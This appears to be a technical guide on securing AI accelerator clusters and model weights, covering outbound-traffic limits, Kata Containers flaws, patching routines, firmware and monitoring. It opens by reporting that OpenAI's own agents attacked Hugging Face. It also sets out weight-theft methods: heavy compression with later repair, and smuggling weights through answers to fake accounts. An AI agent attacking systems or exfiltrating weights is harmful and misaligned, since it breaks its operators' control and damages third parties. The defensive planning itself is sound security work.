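After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. The company also redesigned its network controls so that compromising one program or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

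The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs is the more detailed account of confidential computing, but *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that it is only a high-level overview without an implementation. Apple has deployed a comparable system for its users. Google also has one, but outsiders have trouble verifying it because the code is closed.

To protect its own models, Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) explains that model weights are so large that stealing them takes unusual bandwidth, which gives defenders a chance to notice and block the transfer. The company called these controls "preliminary".

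### Limiting outbound traffic

A limit on outbound traffic still works after an attacker has taken over the driver, the kernel and the hypervisor. It does not slow computation, and it works with any accelerator, which makes it especially useful for non-standard stacks.

If the weights take up 1 terabyte and outbound traffic is limited to 10 megabits per second, sending out all 8 × 10¹² bits takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. A thief can shorten this by compressing the file, or take longer and use only part of the bandwidth to attract less attention.

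| Size of the stolen file | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 250 GB, compressed 4 times | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 62.5 GB, compressed 16 times | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 10 GB, compressed 100 times | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

A thief who compresses the weights by a factor of 16 and sends them at a tenth of the available bandwidth still finishes sooner than one who sends them uncompressed at full speed. An alarm triggered only by high transfer speeds would miss this, so the owner should also track the total volume of data sent over days and weeks.

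*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief who compresses a model's weights by a factor of 16 can later restore them approximately and then train them briefly to repair the damage. A model compressed that far normally works badly, but the thief doesn't need to run the compressed version.

This worked well with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold from 16 bits per weight. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, after a much shorter repair. The claim that large models might shrink 100-fold or more rests mainly on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals, not on a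 full test of the repaired model. A file that already stores its weights in 8 or 4 bits also has less room to shrink. An owner could reasonably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a warning.

Brown and colleagues also model a thief who hides the weights in ordinary answers to fake user accounts. The time in days is

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of fake accounts and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

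The example has a 3.6-terabyte model, 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of 10% and text-only answers. The theft takes 6,000 days without compression and about 188 with 32-fold compression. If *p* is 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. If users also receive one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. The value of *p* is a guess, and the calculation keeps it constant however fast the thief works. A self-hosted service with 500 known users would also notice 200,000 new accounts.

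Many owners could limit a server's outgoing traffic to well below 10 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, a server that produces 2,500 tokens per second sends about 80 kilobits of plain text per second. Formatting around each token can make the traffic many times larger, but a gateway can remove or compress most of that formatting.

The limit on outbound data has to be enforced on a switch or firewall that the server's root account can't change. It should apply to the facility's combined traffic, because a thief who controls ten servers with separate limits can send ten times as much as from one. The BMC network, backups and links to other offices need limits too. A list of allowed destinations also helps, though a thief may be able to use an account at one of them. These measures don't prevent someone from physically removing a disk.

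### Flaws in the isolation software

Kata Containers is open-source software that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine, so code that escapes a container is still inside the virtual machine. Confidential Containers uses Kata to protect pods from the host as well. The genpolicy tool writes rules for each pod that limit which requests the host can make to the virtual machine, and an agent inside the virtual machine enforces them.

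*CVE-2026-77176* (Huber, 2026), announced on 20 August 2026, reports that Kata's genpolicy rules did not properly check mounts and storage. A malicious host operator could place chosen files over sensitive locations, which might reveal confidential data or make the guest accept the attacker's input. Confidential computing is supposed to stop this kind of attacker. The flaw doesn't affect sites that use Kata without genpolicy's protection.

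MITRE's *Kata-containers* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1. The fix was in the public source code, but version 4.1.0, the first release to include it, was not yet out. Upgrading may not be enough, because genpolicy writes the rules when someone prepares a pod. Owners should regenerate the rules and stop the key service from approving the old ones. HOL's *Kata-containers* (2026), checked on 5 October, did not list the flaw as exploited.

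Other Kata flaws from 2026 matter more where administrators trust the host but not the tenants. Averlon's *CVE-2026-50540* describes one, scored 9.6, that let users run a program as root on the host. They could do this by adding a pod annotation that pointed Kata to a configuration file of their choice. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) lists another escape through pod annotations that Kata enabled by default. Administrators can reduce this risk by rejecting pods with annotations they haven't approved.

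INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) describes a missing permission check that let an untrusted host interfere with a confidential guest's memory management. Version 4.0.0 fixed this flaw and the one with the 9.6 score, but sites that upgraded to it had to upgrade again for CVE-2026-77176.

In a fourth case, the virtual machine limited what an attacker could reach. GCVE's *GHSA-WWJ6-VGHV-5P64* (2026) describes a flaw that let a container's user become root in the guest. Kata's developers believed that the host and other guests were safe, except possibly on some Arm servers.

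## A routine for patching and monitoring the stack

Isolation only limits the damage a flaw can do until it is fixed. Someone still has to hear about each flaw, decide how soon to fix it, install the fix without breaking the cluster, and check that it worked. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) advise making most of these decisions in advance, because no organisation has time to assess every new flaw separately. They recommend grouping machines with similar needs and writing a plan for each group. Each plan should cover routine patches, urgent patches, urgent flaws that have no patch yet, and machines that can't be patched.

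It is useful to group accelerator servers for patching by chip model and type of user. Two Gaudi clusters need the same fixes but different deadlines if one serves a single trusted team and the other runs outsiders' containers.

### An inventory that includes firmware

Souppaya and Scarfone say that software should collect version numbers continuously, and that it is no longer good enough to update an inventory with a monthly or quarterly vulnerability scan, as many organisations used to do. They also recommend recording what each machine is for and when it may restart, because a version number alone doesn't show how urgent a fix is.

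The table shows a record for an imaginary Dell server with eight Gaudi 3 cards. The versions of the driver, container runtime, device plugin and metrics exporter come from a sample configuration Intel publishes for its Kubernetes software. The other values are invented.

| Item | Recorded value | Where to read it | Who publishes fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 5.14.0-570.62.1 | The running kernel | Red Hat |
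| Gaudi driver | 1.24.0-1007 | The loaded module | Intel |
| Card firmware | 1.24.0 on seven cards, 1.23.0 on card 5 | Intel's command-line tool, for each card | Intel |
| Container runtime | 1.24.0-1007 | The program on the host | Intel |
| Device plugin | 1.24.0, with the image's hash | Kubernetes | Intel |
| Metrics exporter | 1.24.0-1007, port 41611 | Kubernetes and a port check | Intel |
| vLLM and its Gaudi plugin | 0.26.0 and 0.26.0 | Inside the container image | Each project |
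| BMC firmware | 7.20.30 | The BMC's Redfish interface | Dell |
| Security settings | IOMMU on, not in pass-through | The running kernel | – |
| Use | Two teams, outside images, private weights, restart at 24 hours' notice | The server's owner | – |

Card 5 has older firmware, perhaps because a technician installed it as a replacement after the last update. A record with one firmware version per server would not have shown this difference. The driver version has to come from the loaded module because a server can have a new driver on disk and still be running the old one.

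An ordinary scanner would miss much of what this table lists. It typically logs in to the server, lists the packages that the distribution's package manager installed, and compares them with the distributor's security data. That works for the kernel, but the distributor has no data on a container runtime from Intel's own repository. The scanner would also miss vLLM's plugin, which is a Python package inside an image. The card's firmware is not a package, and the BMC is a separate computer with its own login. A scan without a login detects even less, and Souppaya and Scarfone warn that such scans generally undercount flaws. An administrator can test a scanner's coverage by installing a version of the Gaudi runtime with a known flaw on a test server and checking whether the scanner reports the flaw.

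Version numbers can also be hard to compare. Until ROCm 7.0, AMD's driver had the same version number as ROCm. From ROCm 7.1, the driver has its own numbering, so ROCm 7.1 comes with driver 30.20, according to AMD's release notes. Driver 31.40 fixes the driver crash that AMD disclosed in September 2026. A scanner that compared 31.40 with the ROCm version would mark every server as vulnerable, even patched ones.

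A firmware version read from the card is more reliable than one in a label that management software attaches to the server. Tenstorrent's software records the version in such a label after a successful update, so the label could be wrong if a technician later swaps a card. The software also counts a server as finished once it has recorded a completed update, so it might not update the new card until an administrator forces it to.

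### Where to hear about flaws

No single feed covers the whole server. For the Dell server above, someone would need to follow:

- Intel's advisories, under every name that Intel uses for Gaudi software;
- Dell's notices for the BMC and boot firmware;
- Red Hat's security announcements for the kernel and the container software;
- linux-cve-announce, the mailing list on which the Linux kernel project publishes its CVEs;
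- oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software;
- the security pages of Kubernetes, vLLM and vLLM's Gaudi plugin;
- CISA's list of exploited flaws.

The kernel list carries far too many messages for one person to read, but each one lists the affected source files, so a filter can pick out those in `drivers/accel`, `drivers/gpu/drm` and `drivers/iommu`. The filter should cover the whole graphics directory, not just the vendor's part, because the change_handle flaw was in shared code. It would still miss flaws like Copy Fail, which was in the kernel's encryption code, so administrators also need to read the distributor's announcements.

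Bulletins change after publication. AMD revised its September bulletin on 6 October to remove EPYC and Ryzen Embedded processors, which the flaw turned out not to affect. The bulletin also calls its release dates "target dates", so an administrator should check that the fixed package is available. A script can report changes to the vendor's pages so that staff don't have to reread them.

### Ranking a flaw by who can reach it

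Under a 2021 rule, American federal agencies had to fix each flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by a set date, often two or three weeks after CISA listed it. CISA (2026) changed this on 10 June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires faster fixes for high-risk flaws and lets agencies defer the rest. One reason CISA gave was AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA encourages others to follow it. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the American government, will make its own matching rules mandatory from 7 December.

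The deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can strangers or untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the flaw give the attacker total control or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. The shortest is three days, in some cases with a check for signs of intrusion. The longest is the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild.

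The MegaRAC bypass is on the exploited list and gives total control. If an attacker can automate a flaw like this, agencies have three days to fix it, even on a BMC that is not on the internet. In 2025 they had three weeks. But if a server is not publicly exposed, an accelerator driver flaw that is not on the list can wait for the next major upgrade, even if it gives any local user control of the kernel. On a cluster, that upgrade may be years away.

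Owners of shared accelerator servers can treat CISA's patching deadlines as an outer limit and set shorter ones according to who can call the vulnerable component. CISA's deadline can be too long for a flaw that requires local access, because every tenant on a shared server already has that access.

AMD's September flaw, CVE-2026-43603, shows how this works. It lets a local program crash the driver, and its CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9.

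1. **Which servers have it?** The inventory lists every Instinct server with a driver older than 31.40.
2. **Who can reach it?** AMD's vector says that the attacker has to run code on the machine but needs no special privileges. In practice, the program also has to be able to open the chip's device file. This includes every container with an accelerator, but not a sandbox without one.
3. **What do they gain?** They can stop everyone's work on that server, but AMD expects no loss of confidentiality.
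4. **Is anyone using it?** If CISA lists the flaw or someone publishes an exploit, the deadline gets shorter.

The table gives the resulting deadlines for three clusters, assuming that CISA has not listed the flaw and that attackers can't automate its exploitation. The last two columns are for a flaw with the same reach that gives attackers control of the kernel. The stricter deadlines are only a suggestion.

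| Who can run code | Crash: CISA | Crash: stricter rule | Kernel control: CISA | Kernel control: stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted team, known images | Next upgrade | Next monthly update | Next upgrade | Next monthly update |
| Several teams, outside images | Next upgrade | 14 days | Next upgrade | 3 days |
| Customers who log in over the internet | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |

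In the third row, paying customers count as untrusted, which seems the safer reading of CISA's definition. The plan should specify a temporary measure for when an owner can't patch within three days, such as giving each tenant a whole server.

CISA's method also depends on ratings that may not exist yet. *BOD 26-04* (2026) says that CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for every CVE, but VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found these ratings for only 45.8%. Flaws in uncommon accelerators may well lack them, so owners should expect to answer the questions themselves.

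### Rolling out an update

An owner first needs a compatibility table that lists which combinations of kernel, driver, firmware and runtime work together. The vendor's support matrix is a starting point, and the owner adds each combination that has passed local tests. AMD's Kubernetes software builds a separate driver image for each combination of operating system, kernel and driver, and puts all three in the image's name. AMD's *Kernel Upgrade Guide* describes an optional check of whether the driver will build on a new kernel, which an administrator can run before changing any server.

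An update can then go through these steps:

1. Install it on a test server and run a real model for several hours, comparing its speed and answers with earlier results.
2. Install it on a few production servers. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest waiting days or weeks at this stage for a routine patch, and minutes or hours for an urgent one.
3. Stop sending new work to the next batch of servers. Let short jobs finish and have long ones save their progress.
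4. Install the update, restart if necessary, and test every chip and the links between chips.
5. Read the versions and security settings back from each server before it accepts work again.

Saving a training job's progress can take longer than the 30 seconds Kubernetes normally gives a program to stop. A job writing 1 terabyte at 5 gigabytes per second needs 200 seconds, so its owner has to raise the limit or save before the update begins.

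To undo an update quickly, the administrator needs to keep the old packages and images. Rolling back an update also restores the flaw it fixed, so those servers need temporary protection and a new date for the fix. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend also setting a date for removing temporary protections. For routine patches, they would let users choose a convenient time but force installation once a grace period ends.

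An average patch time can hide the servers that miss the deadline. In an invented example from the guide, the most important machines get critical fixes in an average of 5.2 days, but 4.8% miss their deadline. Exposure lasts until the last affected server has the fix, so a weekly report should list the servers that still need it.

### What the Kubernetes operators automate

A Kubernetes operator is a program that installs and updates other software across a cluster. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes one that begins an upgrade when an administrator enters a new driver version. For each server, it blocks new work, removes the pods that use GPUs, loads the new driver, tests it and reopens the server. It updates one server at a time by default, so a cluster of 64 would need four days if each server took 1.5 hours, as in the earlier cost example.

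By default, the operator doesn't wait for jobs to finish before an update. An administrator has to specify which pods it should wait for, and can set a time limit so that one long job doesn't delay the update indefinitely. Upgrading the operator itself could also remove running GPU jobs before version 26.7.0, according to NVIDIA's release notes, when the upgrade changed only descriptive labels.

AMD's *Driver Upgrade Guide* describes a similar process, but automatic upgrades are off until an administrator enables them. AMD's operator restarts each server after the upgrade by default and marks an upgrade as timed out after two hours.

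Both operators normally stop a driver rollout when a quarter of the servers are unavailable. AMD's operator counts servers whose upgrade failed towards this limit, so a faulty driver could disable 16 servers in a cluster of 64 before the rollout stopped. An administrator can lower the limit to two or three servers.

Neither guide describes an automatic return to the old driver. If an upgrade fails on a server, an administrator has to repair the server and restart the upgrade. The operators also don't pause after the first few servers to check how a real workload runs. With NVIDIA's operator, an administrator can add this pause by labelling the other servers to be skipped and removing the labels a few days later.

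Staff should also check which automatic health tests ran, because AMD's test runner reports a pass if some tests passed and the others were skipped. AMD's operator can run a public set of GPU tests, but its more thorough field health check needs a licensed image from AMD.

Some smaller vendors offer much of the same automation. *NPU Driver Upgrade Workflow*, from the South Korean chip company Rebellions, covers waiting for jobs to finish, emptying servers of work, restarting them and limiting how many are upgraded at once. Tenstorrent's *Continuous Operations* describes an operator that can empty a server, rebuild the driver and load it. Intel's list of settings for Gaudi includes none for comparable automation.

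| Vendor | Before replacing the driver | Servers at a time | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Removes GPU jobs, after waiting for any that the administrator selected | One by default | Normally just reloads the driver |
| AMD | Removes GPU jobs | One by default | Yes by default |
| Rebellions | Waits for jobs or removes them, depending on the settings | Adjustable | Optional |
| Tenstorrent | Empties the server if the administrator enables this | Ask the vendor | Normally just reloads the driver |
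| Intel Gaudi | No setting listed | No setting listed | No setting listed |

The owner of a Gaudi cluster can write a script that moves jobs off a few servers, updates the driver, runs a test job and stops at the first failure. Someone has to maintain the script and should try it out before the first urgent flaw appears.

Operators can also leave some servers out of driver updates. NVIDIA's operator does not manage drivers installed directly on the host. Tenstorrent's *Driver Management* describes a service that stays idle if it finds such a driver. An administrator could enter a new version and assume the whole cluster had it, when servers with manually installed drivers still had the old one.

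Building the driver may be difficult on an isolated network. Red Hat's *Installing the AMD GPU Operator* says that AMD's operator needs full internet access because it builds the driver inside the cluster. But AMD's release notes say that version 1.4.1 can build drivers without a connection on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Owners should test this with their own versions. It is safer to build the image elsewhere and copy it in than to open the network for each update, which would undo the limits on outbound traffic.

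An operator needs broad permissions to do all this. Intel's instructions, for example, allow privileged containers throughout the operator's part of the cluster. Anyone who can change an operator's settings may be able to install a different kernel driver on every server, so few accounts should have that access.

### Why firmware takes longer

Firmware updates have fewer tools, and mistakes are harder to undo. According to Tenstorrent, its operator takes about 40 seconds per server to write new firmware, plus the time to move work off the server. Tenstorrent's *Firmware Management* warns that if an administrator turns off that step, the update may conflict with running work. Intel's operator can write Gaudi firmware only if the card's write protection is already off. The owner should turn it back on immediately after the update, because an attacker with root could otherwise write firmware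 too. Intel's procedure for OpenShift works only on single-server clusters.

Many chips read firmware from flash only when they power up, so an ordinary restart may leave the old version running. The administrator then has to shut the server down completely, wait, and start it again. The BMC needs its own restart, and some boards have to be unplugged. The vendor's instructions should specify which applies. The update is finished only when the card itself reports the new version.

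NIST's 2018 firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, recommend protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes, and recovering to a trusted version. Recovery also matters in ordinary maintenance, because a power failure during an update can leave a card unable to start. Before updating a whole cluster, the owner should know whether a card can recover from a failed update using a spare copy of its firmware or has to go back to the vendor.

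### What to monitor

Monitoring can catch an attack on an unpublished flaw, but an intruder who controls the kernel can change what the server reports about itself. The table lists seven signals and their limits.

| Signal | What it could reveal | What an intruder in the kernel or firmware could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules and their signatures | Unsigned code, or a module that the server never normally uses | Code added to the kernel without a module |
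| Programs that open the chip's device files | An unexpected program calling the driver | The commands it sends later, and new entries in the log |
| Driver crashes and chip resets | Failed attempts to exploit a flaw | A successful attack that causes no crash, or false health reports |
| New listening ports | A back door or a badly configured agent | The port, from tools on the same host |
| Firmware measurements | Firmware that changed before the last start | Code that took over the chip after it started |
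| BMC logins | A stolen password or a new account | The login records, if the intruder controls the BMC |
| Outbound volume | A large transfer of data | Little, if a switch outside the server does the counting |

Each server should send its log entries to another machine as soon as they are written. An intruder can then stop new entries but can't erase those already sent. If a server suddenly stops sending logs, that should trigger an alert.

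Module loads are useful to monitor because an accelerator server normally uses the same few modules every day. On many systems, Linux loads the module behind Copy Fail only when a program asks for it, so its appearance on a model server would have been suspicious. Linux sets a warning flag when it loads an out-of-tree or unsigned module, but that flag is always set with Intel's or Tenstorrent's own driver, so the alert has to compare the loaded modules with an approved list.

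Linux's audit system can record which programs open an accelerator's device files. Tenstorrent names its files `/dev/tenstorrent/0`, `/dev/tenstorrent/1` and so on, and AMD's compute driver uses `/dev/kfd`. On a server that only runs a model, the only programs expected to open these files are the inference workers, the monitoring agent and perhaps the device plugin. On a research cluster where users run their own code, alerts on unexpected programs produce too many false alarms to be much use.

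Crashes are often hardware faults, and AMD's software can restart a server automatically after repeated memory errors or other faults. A restart gets the server working again quickly, but it also clears the memory, which may hold the only evidence of an intrusion. The owner can have the software save the kernel log and error counts elsewhere before each restart, and can set aside any server that crashes twice in a week without explanation.

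Health monitoring may be off during a driver upgrade. NVIDIA tells administrators to switch off its NVSentinel health monitor on servers being upgraded, because it could otherwise keep taking them out of service. Tenstorrent's operator also pauses its monitoring during upgrades. The last step of an update should be to confirm that monitoring is back on.

Updates can also change which ports are open. Version 1.5.0 of AMD's operator moved the connection between the exporter and GPU-Agent from the network to a local socket, which closes the network route behind the May 2026 flaw. The same release lets administrators run the exporter and the device plugin on the host's network. A port scan from another machine before and after each update shows which ports have changed. It can also find a port that an intruder has hidden from the host's own tools, unless the back door responds only to a secret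 signal.

Staff can send all administrative connections to BMCs through one well-guarded server. Any BMC login without a matching session on that server then needs investigating. Intel's Gaudi operator can install a program that collects readings from the BMC. This program needs a route from the cluster to the BMC, so its account should have read-only access to just the data it needs.

Staff can safely test most of these alerts once a quarter by opening a device file from an unapproved account, loading a harmless module, logging in directly to a BMC and sending a large dummy file to an outside address. Any test that nobody notices points to a gap in the monitoring.

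### What to require before buying

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before paying. Souppaya and Scarfone list eight questions to ask vendors, including how quickly the vendor fixes flaws, how many years it will keep fixing them, how disruptive updates are and whether customers can uninstall them. They also suggest asking whether the vendor bundles patches. Bundling matters for accelerators because a small security fix may come only with a new runtime that needs weeks of testing.

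Vendors can answer these questions with promises, so the table pairs each requirement with a test. Most of the tests need a borrowed card or server.

| Requirement | What the contract should say | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | End dates for security fixes to the driver, firmware and container images | Compare the dates promised for the previous chip with what the vendor delivered |
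| Advisories | A notice for every security fix, with the affected and fixed versions | Read the past year's notices next to the release notes |
| Driver source | The right to build and change the driver | Build it on the distribution's newest kernel |
| Signed firmware | Rejection of altered and withdrawn versions, and recovery from a failed update | With the vendor's agreement, try to install an old version and interrupt an update |
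| Emergency fixes | A named contact, with deadlines for temporary advice and for a fix | Send a practice report and time the reply |

The support commitment should last as long as the owner plans to use the hardware and should list the operating systems it covers. In emergencies, a deadline for temporary advice may be more useful than a deadline for the fix, because an owner who learns within a day which function to block can often keep working.

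A buyer of a few servers probably can't negotiate all of this, but they can still run the tests and choose the vendor whose usual practice comes closest. The price comparison should include a test server and the staff time to write any missing update scripts, because on a small order these could cost more than the discount on a less common chip.
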